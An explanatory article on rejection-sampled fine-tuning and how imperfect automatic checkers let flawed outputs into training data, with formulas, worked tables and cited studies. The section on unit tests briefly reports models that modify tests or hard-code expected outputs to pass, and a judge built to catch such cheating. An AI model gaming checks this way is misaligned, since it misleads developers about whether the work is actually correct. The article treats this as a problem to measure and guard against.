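# How imperfect automatic checkers shape rejection-sampled fine-tuning data

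## What is rejection-sampled fine-tuning, and what does the checker decide?

In rejection-sampled fine-tuning (RFT), a developer has a model attempt each task several times, runs an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each attempt, and fine-tunes a language model on the accepted ones. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Human experts can also write those examples, but that takes time and money. The checker, which research papers usually call a verifier, may be a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key, or a second language model.

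The checker determines which examples the model is trained on, but it rarely tests everything that makes an output good. For example, an answer key tests only a solution's final answer, not the steps before it. The features a checker tests are its checked properties. A blind spot is a class of errors that violates none of these properties, so outputs with those errors enter the training data just as flawless ones do.

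### One prompt, step by step

A toy problem might ask how many pens there are in two boxes that hold two pens each. The developer first draws k candidate solutions from the model, with enough randomness in word choice that the candidates differ. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues named the method in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), where they drew up to 100 candidates per question for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

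Yuan and colleagues then dropped every solution with a wrong final answer or a calculation that failed when they evaluated it in Python. Most candidates for the pen problem will multiply and write 2 × 2 = 4, but one might add the number of boxes to the number of pens in a box and write 2 + 2 = 4. The answer matches the key and the equation is true, so the checker accepts the solution. With three boxes, the same reasoning would give five pens instead of six.

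Easy questions yield far more accepted solutions than hard ones, so most recipes keep only some, and the three rules described here do so without testing whether the reasoning is sound. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Yuan and colleagues got an average of 53.3 correct solutions per question from 100 samples, but only 5.25 distinct lists of equations, and they kept one solution per list. This rule keeps the faulty pen solution because its equation differs from the others, but keeps only one of the dozens of sound solutions that share the same equations. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, drew 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per coding problem and kept at most ten. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), on recommender systems, takes the first of eight samples that passes.

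The last step is training by next-token imitation: the model learns to give a higher probability to each word (strictly, each token) of the accepted text, given the words before it. Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the output, and V for the checker's verdict, 1 or 0. The contribution of one sampled output to the training loss is then

loss = − V × [ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + … ]

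If V is 0, the whole expression is 0, and the rejected output has no effect on training. If V is 1, the model is trained to imitate every token of the output, even though the verdict may depend only on a single number at the end. Those tokens include "2 + 2", which the checker never examined for sense.

If every candidate for a prompt fails, the prompt drops out of the training data. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, found that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model almost always failed on about 18% of the problems in one large dataset. Discarding failed attempts also loses useful training material, even when the checker is right to reject them. In the same paper, placing selected wrong attempts before a correct one, joined by a short prompt to reflect, beat plain RFT on the same correct solutions by an average of about 3 points over six benchmarks for one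 model and 2.1 points for another. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, got a similar result on software repair. They kept the failed runs but switched off the loss on steps that a critic model judged wrong, and the share of issues resolved rose by 3.7%, against 2.4% for plain RFT.

### Where the method came from

The method is slightly older than its name. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model answer questions with written rationales, kept the rationales that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, about the same as a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. They saw it as an advantage that nobody had to check the rationales, because they assumed that reasoning that leads to a right answer is better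 than reasoning that doesn't.

Zelikman and colleagues also saw that this assumption is weak when a model can guess the answer. With five options, a guess is right one time in five whatever the reasoning, and they left filtering out bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem. In their experiments, sampling with more randomness made right answers with wrong reasoning more common, and the written-out steps for arithmetic drifted into nonsense.

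Three variants followed in 2023. In April, *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) replaced the answer key with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score each output, and kept the highest-scoring of K samples. This rule sets no minimum score, so the best of K poor outputs still enters the training data. In August, Yuan and colleagues published their recipe. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on its own accepted solutions raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling accepted solutions from several models raised it to 49.3%. In December, Singh and colleagues repeated the cycle of generating, filtering and training for several rounds, under the name ReST-EM. Performance on competition mathematics kept improving over several rounds, while coding performance made most of its gain in the first round and then declined. Singh and colleagues also tried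 a technique from STaR that gives the model the correct answer to a problem it failed and has it write a rationale for that answer. In their preliminary tests, this produced many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

RFT now often prepares a model for reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating outputs and learns from a reward for each. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this order for an open-weight, 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection. An earlier version of the model attempts tasks from every training domain, and the team filters the attempts for correctness and quality. The model then trains briefly to imitate the attempts that pass, which establishes formats, tool use and reasoning habits before a much larger reinforcement-learning run. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which covers models that answer weather questions by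 writing and running code, uses RFT both before reinforcement learning and on its own. A 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit with the required tool on 31.7% of its attempts, and a 27-billion-parameter model did so on 55.0%.

### What each kind of checker tests

Almost every checker compares the output with a reference: an answer key, a test suite, a source document or a recorded decision. If the reference is wrong, even a checker that works perfectly will accept wrong outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups checkers by what they compare an output with. A slightly finer division is useful here.

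Answer matching extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. It doesn't check the reasoning, so it can accept a flawed solution that reaches the right answer, as in the pen problem. It can also reject a correct answer if the conversion misses an equivalent form. For example, a checker that compares strings will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

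Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its behaviour with what the test's writer expected. They don't show how the program behaves on other inputs, or whether the code is secure or readable. They also may not show how the program passed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions models that modify the tests or hard-code the expected outputs. Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter. Lean verifies mechanically that a proof establishes a formal statement, but, as Gupta and Joshi point out, it doesn't verify that the statement expresses the intended problem.

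Schema and rule checks test form. In addition to checking the answer, *Zephyrus-R1* checks that the final block holds valid JSON (a standard data format) with finite values, and that the server's log shows at least one call to the tool that the question requires. The log proves that the call happened, but not that the answer depends on what the tool returned.

Source-grounding checks compare what an output reports with its source. *TACO* (2026) studies models that use code to examine images. Its filter re-runs every block of code and discards attempts whose stated results differ from the real ones, because imitating them would teach a model to invent tool results. For documents, the simplest check looks up each quotation in the source. A contract summary can pass this check even if it accurately quotes the wrong clause or omits a later clause that overrides the quoted one.

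An LLM judge is a language model that acts as the checker, usually under written instructions. It can assess reasoning, relevance and tone, which string comparison cannot, so developers use it where the other families of checker are inadequate. *TACO* uses one to score the coherence of the reasoning after the code has passed. Nobody can list with confidence the properties a judge checks, because its verdict may depend on something other than those named in its instructions. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on post-training, cites research showing that language models are inconsistent evaluators and favour their own generations, which is a problem when one model both writes and judges. A judge also cannot assess what it does not receive. For example, Reflection's judge for cheating on software tasks received only the final code change.

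Developers often stack these checks. An error then gets into the data only if every check misses it, but one wrong rejection is enough to discard a good output.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a model writes 100 outputs, of which 60 are good and 40 bad, and a checker sorts them as follows.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Bad outputs | 10 | 30 | 40 |
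| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The ten bad outputs that the checker accepted are false accepts, and the false-accept rate is their share of all bad outputs, 10 out of 40, or 25%. The six good outputs it rejected are false rejects, and the false-reject rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. The model is trained on the accepted outputs, and the fraction of these that are bad is the contamination share, here 10 out of 64, or 15.6%. Unlike the false-accept rate, the contamination share also depends on how many bad outputs the model wrote. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives it from Bayes' theorem as (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε), where α is the share of good outputs and ε is the false-accept rate. This formula assumes no false rejects, so with the table's numbers it gives 14.3%, which is slightly too low because the denominator still includes the six rejected good outputs.

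All of this assumes a standard for "good". Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, express it as a hypothetical perfect verifier, which is impractical or impossible to run, so developers use a less demanding one instead. The choice of standard determines whether the solution that added boxes to pens is a correct accept, because only the final answer matters, or a false accept, because the reasoning matters too. Here, an output is bad if a competent expert would reject it after reading all of it.

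The table also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given whether the output is truly good, nothing else about the prompt or output makes the error more or less likely, and systematic if it follows some feature of the prompt or output. They deliberately built systematic errors into a checker. One pattern rejected correct answers written in a particular mathematical format, and another accepted wrong answers close to the right number. The ten false accepts in the table could be unrelated mistakes, or they could all be solutions that add boxes to pens. The error rates would be the same, but in the second case the training data would contain ten demonstrations of one mistake.

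*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) argues that in RFT a false accept adds a wrong example to the data, while a false reject only withholds one of many interchangeable correct ones. This holds if the false rejects are scattered across tasks. But *VerifierBench* (2026), which tested checkers that language models wrote for agent tasks, found that between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejects came from checkers that failed every output on their task, good or bad. A task with such a checker contributes nothing to the training set, so no correct example remains to replace the rejected ones.

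### Exact rules and stand-ins

Some rule sets define the thing they test. The rules of chess determine whether a move is legal, and there is no further fact about legality that they could miss. If a program that implements them accepts an illegal move, the program has a bug, and anyone with the rule book can find it. (Whether the move is any good is a separate question, which the rules do not touch.)

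Some checkers test a proxy for quality, such as whether a clinical note has every required heading. A hospital wants an accurate and complete record that the next clinician can act on, and the headings stand in for that because a program can test for them. But a note with every heading can still give the wrong dose, and an excellent note can fail because its author merged two sections. Debugging the program won't prevent these errors, because it is correctly applying rules that differ from an expert's judgment. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes medical data among the cases that have no deterministic verifier and must rely on somebody's judgment, so the criteria and the judge become part of the data.

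Code and mathematics are closer to chess, but their checkers are less complete. An answer key can be used to check the final answer exactly, but not the derivation. A test suite covers only some of the requirements in a specification, which often nobody has written down in full. In a description of a filtered dataset, "correct" therefore means "accepted by this checker", and how much more it means depends on how closely the checker's rules match what an expert would require.

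## How does filtering change the mix of errors in the data?

When a checker rejects some outputs, each output it accepts becomes a larger share of the training data. An error can therefore be more common in the training data than in the model's original outputs. Whether errors in the checker's blind spot become more common depends on what else is wrong with the outputs that contain them and on how hard the prompts are.

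### The filtered distribution

Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model responds to prompt x with output y, and V(x, y) for the checker's verdict, again 1 or 0. The accepted outputs follow a new distribution, q:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × V(x, y) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the probability that the checker accepts an output drawn at random for prompt x. Multiplying by V sets the probability of every rejected output to zero, and dividing by Z(x) scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the checker accepts three quarters of the outputs, Z(x) is 0.75, and each accepted output becomes a third more probable.

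Filtering multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so it never changes the odds between two of them. If the model writes a certain flawless solution twice as often as a certain flawed one, and both pass, the flawless one is still twice as common in the data. Filtering also can't add outputs the model never writes, because q is zero wherever p is zero. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses this limit, which is set by the generator's coverage, and shows that coverage and the checker's error rates together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

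For a whole class of errors, such as missing facts, the formula for q gives

rate after filtering = rate before filtering × (acceptance rate of outputs with the error ÷ acceptance rate of all outputs)

Filtering makes an error more common in the data if outputs containing it pass the checker more often than the average output. An error that the checker can't detect won't necessarily become more common, because the checker may reject the same outputs for other reasons.

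### Four meanings of "amplified"

The claim that filtering "amplifies" the errors a checker misses can mean four different things:

- these errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain
- a larger fraction of the training data contains them
- the trained model makes them more often than the original model did
- they keep growing over repeated rounds of filtering and training

Filtering almost always increases the share of remaining errors that the checker can't detect, but showing that these errors have become more common in the data takes separate evidence. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 25% have an error the checker can detect and 20% have one it can't, and the two kinds of error are independent. Then 600 drafts are flawless, 200 have only a detectable error, 150 have only an undetectable one, and 50 have both. The checker rejects the 250 drafts with a detectable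 error. Of the 750 that remain, 150 have an undetectable error, which is still 20%. But before filtering, half of the 400 faulty drafts had an undetectable error, and now all of the faulty drafts do. Someone who reads only the mistakes in the filtered data will therefore see only undetectable errors, even though these are no more common than before and the share of flawless drafts has risen from 60% to 80%.

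The rate itself can rise only if drafts with one kind of error are less likely to have the other. Suppose that half of the 1,000 drafts are terse and half are full. A terse draft has a 40% chance of omitting an important fact and a 10% chance of adding an unsupported claim. For a full draft, the chances are 10% and 40%. Within each type, the two errors are independent. The checker looks only for unsupported claims.

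| | Drafts | Accepted | Omissions before | Omissions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 500 | 450 | 200 | 180 |
| Full | 500 | 300 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 250 (25%) | 210 (28%) |

The checker never tests for omissions, but it rejects four times as many full drafts as terse ones, so terse drafts go from half of the data to 60%. Drafts with an omission pass 84% of the time and all drafts pass 75% of the time, and 25% × 84 ÷ 75 is 28%. The data is still better overall, since the share of drafts with neither error rises from 54% to 72%. It is worse in one respect, and the checker's own statistics will not reveal it. (Real omissions in clinical notes come up in a later section.)

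Filtering can also reduce errors that the checker does not detect. Suppose instead that half the drafts are careful, with a 10% chance of each error, and half are careless, with a 40% chance of each. The same filter now lowers the omission rate from 25% to 22%, because it removes more of the careless drafts, which have more omissions as well as more unsupported claims. Code seems closer to this case. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked models to write programs that followed conventions for naming, comments and length. Programs that passed a basic test suite but failed a more thorough one broke these conventions more often than correct programs did. A stricter test suite would therefore also remove some badly styled code, even without testing for style.

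Neither example shows what the trained model will do. If training made the model reproduce q exactly, it would omit a fact in 28% of its drafts, the same rate as in the data. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that a model trained by reinforcement learning, with the checker's verdict as its reward, also approaches q as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero. Fine-tuning on a limited set of examples brings the model only part of the way to q. The model may learn the terseness of the accepted drafts more easily than it learns to avoid unsupported claims, but only experiments can settle whether it does.

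A model that copied q exactly would also prevent errors in the blind spot from growing over rounds, because all of its outputs would pass and a second filtering with the same checker would remove nothing. These errors keep growing only if the new model still makes some visible errors for the checker to remove. A later section shows this by taking the terse and full drafts through further rounds.

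### Hard prompts and the contamination share

Filtering also shifts the mix of errors between prompts. Most datasets contain both easy and hard prompts. In one dataset, the model that Deng and colleagues sampled from almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed on 18%. Even if a checker is equally reliable on every prompt, a larger share of the outputs it accepts will be wrong on hard prompts than on easy ones.

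The contamination formula from the previous section shows why. Write a for the model's success rate on a prompt, the share of its outputs that are good, and e for the false-accept rate. With no false rejects, the checker accepts all a × n good outputs out of n, and a fraction e of the (1 − a) × n bad ones, so n cancels and

contamination share = (1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

Now take a checker that accepts 5% of bad outputs, and sample 100 outputs on each of two prompts.

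| | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Contamination share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt (a = 0.5) | 50 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Hard prompt (a = 0.05) | 5 | 4.75 | 49% |
| Both together | 55 | 7.25 | 12% |

The checker accepts about twice as many bad outputs on the hard prompt as on the easy one, but the drop in good outputs from 50 to 5 matters more. False rejects further increase the share of accepted outputs that are bad. If the checker also rejected half of the good outputs on the hard prompt, that share would rise from 49% to 66%.

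The last row of the table applies if the developer keeps every accepted output. The easy prompt then supplies 84% of the data and dilutes the bad outputs from the hard one. If the developer instead keeps one accepted output per prompt, each prompt supplies half of the data, and the contamination share is the average of 5% and 49%, or about 27%. The model, the checker and the prompts are all the same, and a rule meant only to balance the dataset has more than doubled the contamination. (This assumes that the developer samples until something passes, which takes about two attempts on the easy prompt and ten on the hard one.)

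Developers still have good reasons to balance their data. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a well-known dataset built by rejection sampling from competition problems. It had no accepted solution for 51.1% of the problems at the highest difficulty level, and that level supplied only 10.5% of the samples. They tried two remedies. One keeps sampling until each problem has 40 accepted solutions, and the other collects solutions in proportion to a problem's difficulty, up to 192 for the hardest. Models trained on either set of about 590,000 examples outperformed models trained on a plain rejection-sampled set of the same size. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more recent example of the practice, which gives every problem 2 attempts, the unsolved ones 10 more, and those still unsolved another 100.

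In the two-prompt example, equal numbers per prompt give the 27% above, and numbers proportional to difficulty give about 34%. The hard problems may still teach enough to make up for the bad solutions, so the remedies aren't necessarily a mistake. But the results in *DART-Math* can't show how many bad solutions were included with the hard problems. Tong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a correct final answer doesn't imply correct reasoning, but they treat the two as the same throughout.

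### What experts found in the accepted solutions

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues tested whether solutions that take more attempts to find are more often bad. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and an answer-matching checker accepted or rejected each one. They sorted the problems into three groups. In the "2 attempts" group, exactly one of the first two solutions passed. In the "3–4 attempts" group, the first two failed and at least one of the next two passed. In the "5–8 attempts" group, the first four failed and at least one of the next four passed.

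They drew 100 accepted solutions at random from each group. Three mathematics PhDs graded them, one grader per solution, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two LLM judges each graded 1,000 accepted solutions per group, with instructions to fail lucky guesses and unjustified jumps. The table gives the contamination share, the percentage of accepted solutions that each grader judged bad.

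| Grader | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, each expert figure has a margin of error of 9 or 10 percentage points. The difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be. Only one expert graded each solution, so we don't know how often the experts would have disagreed. The groups also leave out the easiest problems, where the first two solutions both passed. An ordinary RFT dataset would include them, so its overall contamination share could well be below 28%.

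The LLM judges found the same trend, but one reported about half as many bad solutions as the experts did, and the other about a quarter. A developer could use such a judge to find which prompts are most contaminated, but would badly underestimate how contaminated they are.

The false-accept rate also seems to vary between problems, judging by the expert figures. If about half of all attempts pass in the "2 attempts" group and one in six in the "5–8 attempts" group, the experts' results imply that the checker accepted roughly 22% of bad solutions in the first group and 9% in the second. The calculation is rough, but the difference makes sense for answer matching, where bad reasoning passes only if it happens to produce the right number. Deng and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to be more varied on harder problems, so they may match the right answer less often. If so, the checker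 was more reliable on the harder problems, but the solutions it accepted there were still worse because so few attempts were good.

Rao and colleagues also estimated the risk that a single late success is a bad solution. If only one of N attempts passes, the natural estimate of the pass rate is 1/N, part of which must come from false accepts. With a false-accept rate of 5%, the estimated chance that the accepted solution is bad is 5% for N = 2, 37% for N = 8 and 79% for N = 16. It reaches 100% at N = 20, because false accepts alone would produce an average of one pass in 20 attempts. These estimates ignore uncertainty about the true success rate, but Rao and colleagues prove that the risk still rises with N after averaging over that uncertainty.

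They aimed to improve preference training, which differs from RFT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one accepted and one rejected, and raises the probability of the accepted one relative to the rejected one. Drawing many samples helps to find such pairs on hard problems. Rao and colleagues instead propose PACE, which samples only two solutions. If both fail, the model uses the correct answer to rewrite one of them, and a further check tests whether the rewritten reasoning leads to that answer on its own.

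A larger and probably more contaminated dataset did not reliably produce a worse model. For Llama-3.1-8B, DPO with 16 samples per problem produced three times as many training pairs as DPO with two, but a slightly lower average score (20.7% against 21.7%). PACE scored 22.2%. For Qwen3-4B, DPO scored higher with 16 samples than with two (57.8% against 56.7%), and PACE scored 57.5%.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". Sampling 16 solutions turned up one that matched a false zero 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% for two samples. Yet after four rounds, the model trained with 16 samples scored 19.1% and the one trained with two scored 12.7%, apparently because two samples yielded too few usable pairs. PACE scored 20.4%.

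None of these scores are results about RFT. When the researchers trained Llama to imitate PACE's corrected solutions, without using the rejected ones, its score fell from 17.9% before training to 11.0%. The expert grading applies more readily to RFT because experts graded the accepted solutions themselves, rather than a model trained on them.

A separate human review supports the link between problem difficulty and contamination. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators check solutions step by step, ignoring slips that didn't affect the answer. For a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model, the share of flawed solutions among those with the right answer was higher on harder benchmarks. On a difficult competition set, this share was higher for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B than for a specialised model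 with only 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because Llama skipped more steps and made more logical errors. The contamination share therefore depends on how a model writes its solutions as well as on its success rate, especially if graders count a missing step as an error.

### More samples and stricter thresholds

When a developer has too few good outputs on hard prompts, sampling more produces more good outputs and proportionally more false accepts. If 49% of the outputs that pass on a prompt are bad, one that passes on the thousandth attempt is as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first.

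Stroebl and colleagues measured the resulting limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks. They used the original unit tests as the checker and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide which programs were really correct. Weaker models had a higher share of false accepts among the programs that passed. For many of them, even unlimited sampling could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

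They also observed that the share of false accepts rises with the number of attempts. This can happen even if every attempt is independent, because easy tasks pass early and those still waiting for a first pass are mostly hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they approximated the tasks as 58% easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and 42% hard, with a success rate of 0.13, and the tests as accepting 25% of incorrect programs. Under this approximation, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are incorrect. The share is 42% for tasks that get their first pass on the second attempt and 58% for those that get it on the third. It then levels off near 63%, which is the share of incorrect programs among those that pass on hard tasks.

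The same values also make the comparison between selection rules more realistic. Keeping every program that passes gives a contamination share of 16%, and keeping one per task gives 28%. Capping the number of attempts would lower the 28% figure, but it would do so by dropping hard tasks from the data. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that a weak model with an imperfect checker can't produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model, but they did not train any models to test this.

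The other obvious remedy is a stricter checker. An LLM judge may rate each solution from 0 to 10, for example, and the developer then chooses the score that a solution needs to pass. Each threshold has a false-accept rate, F, and a share of good outputs accepted, T, which is one minus the false-reject rate. Plotting T against F for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Dorner and colleagues use it to express the share of accepted outputs that are good, again with a for the model's success rate:

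share good = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

If T is 1, this equals one minus the contamination share from the earlier formula. In general, the result depends on the ratio of T to F. A stricter threshold lowers both, so it reduces contamination only if it cuts the number of accepted bad outputs by a larger percentage than the number of accepted good ones.

As the threshold gets stricter, F and T both approach zero, and the ratio approaches s, the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point. The share of good outputs then approaches sa / (sa + 1 − a) and goes no higher, no matter how many outputs the developer discards. On the hard prompt from earlier, where a is 0.05, a slope of 20 leaves a contamination share of 49% in the limit. Reducing that share to 5% would require a slope of 361. The limit disappears only if some threshold rejects every bad output and still accepts some good ones.

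Raising the score threshold removes errors that the judge scores low, but not errors in a systematic blind spot, which it scores as highly as correct work. Suppose a judge gives full marks to solutions that add the number of boxes to the number of pens and happen to reach the right answer. No threshold can remove these solutions without also removing the good ones that get full marks.

Results at a loose threshold also don't reveal where this limit lies. Dorner and colleagues proved that the accuracy observed up to a given strictness is compatible with any accuracy, from zero to perfect, at stricter thresholds. Even if the ROC curve has the usual concave shape, which rules out a decline, further tightening could bring perfect accuracy or almost no improvement. In their experiment with Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to grade-school problems, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the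 same accuracy when the filtering was light, but clearly different accuracy when it was more selective. A developer who has experts grade a pilot dataset therefore needs to filter it at the threshold that the final dataset will use.

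## Which errors do automatic checkers accept, and which good outputs do they reject?

The formulas in the previous section use a checker's error rates as inputs, and measured rates differ widely. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi take these figures from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), by Cai, Wang and colleagues.

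A checker accepts some bad outputs when it tests less than the task requires, and rejects some good ones when it tests something the task doesn't require. Many checkers do both. Most of the measurements below come from reinforcement learning research, but they use fixed sets of outputs, like the set that a round of RFT filters.

### Right answers in the wrong form

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used GPT-4o to determine which final answers were equivalent to the answer key, and its judgments closely matched those of two human annotators. On four mathematics datasets, about 99% or more of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they rejected between 5% and 22% of the right answers. On general science questions, at least 98% of the accepted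 answers were right, but the checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of the right answers.

A rule-based checker recognises an equivalent form of an answer only if somebody has written a rule for it. Rejected answers included 45° where the key had π/4, and n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the key used the symbol for choosing 4 things from n. Science answers take more forms than mathematical ones, so they need more rules. The simplest of the three checkers, which mostly compares strings, had the highest false-reject rate on every dataset.

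*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to re-mark 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of these answers correct, and a manual review of 200 of those answers found only one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not the false-reject rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. That rate was probably 10% or somewhat more, because the study sampled about a million answers in all, four for each of more than 250,000 problems.

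These false rejects were systematic. The most common cause was ordinary language in the model's answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. RFT data filtered with this checker would therefore have too few problems whose answers contain words or intervals, even if the model can solve them.

Checkers can also reject correct answers because of trivial formatting. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With the default settings of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and two configurations of this library disagreed on half of the rewrites. A different checker made no mistakes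 on the rewrites it could process, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of all the rewrites, which in RFT has the same effect as rejecting them. Models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often, so these aren't false-reject rates for real outputs. The results still support Li and colleagues' advice to report the checker's version and its rule for extracting answers alongside claims of correctness.

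Xin also found false accepts in a checker that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. The checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the right answer was smaller. If the right answer to a counting problem were 20,000, it would accept a solution that missed one case and gave 19,999.

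### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Huang and colleagues checked only whether the final answer was right. The experts in *Mining or Synthesis?* also read the reasoning, so they judged far more of the accepted solutions bad.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified the errors in such reasoning. They collected 680 responses, four to each of 170 questions, from a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. A language model proposed a list of error types, which four annotators with training in advanced mathematics refined after examining the responses. The table shows how many flawed solutions with a correct answer fell under each type.

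| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, which happens to be true | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then states a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the right answer after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
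| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These errors aren't equally serious. Many teachers would overlook a missing check that x isn't zero, but not cancelled digits, so the share of solutions that count as bad depends on how strict the graders are. The annotators found flaws in 35% of a larger set of 859 solutions with right answers, which came from this model and a second one. The share ranged from 14% on MATH-500 questions to 53% on olympiad questions.

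Miracle steps may come partly from memory. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was on the list for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. A model that can recall the answer can write it down even when its derivation is wrong, and answer matching will accept the result.

As a remedy, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each problem. They trained a small model to score solutions against these rubrics, and its score replaced the final-answer check as the reward in reinforcement learning. Solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and those with neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to more detailed reasoning.

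Gemini, not the annotators, identified the errors in this comparison. The counts exclude solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, so they can't show whether errors the rubrics miss became more or less common. The small scoring model missed some errors, since 17.6% of the solutions with its highest scores were flawed.

### Tests that check too little or too much

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, generated many more test inputs for HumanEval and exposed wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. Gupta and Joshi put the largest drop in measured success at 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts a model gets.

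*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) made a similar comparison for MBPP, extending its test suite from about three tests per task to about 105. Of the programs by a 1.5-billion-parameter model that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones. This is a share of accepted programs, so it measures contamination rather than the false-accept rate. It varied greatly between tasks, and on about two thirds of them, every sampled program that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. A test suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time, so these errors persist when the tests are rerun.

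The extended tests also produce errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones during the model's training, and found that only 47.6% were actually wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). In most of the other cases, the extended tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task rules out, required a different convention or hit a resource limit. The share of wrong programs was 68.8% under the first version of Zhang's audit rules, and fell as the rules came to cover more of these cases. Stroebl and colleagues used the same extended suite as their standard of correctness, so some of the false accepts they counted may have been correct programs.

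Tests for real software can also be too strict. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix reported issues in open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the tests require specific implementation details or check functions that the task never describes. OpenAI had created this version of the benchmark partly to remove such tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that the original tests were often too specific or unrelated to the issue.

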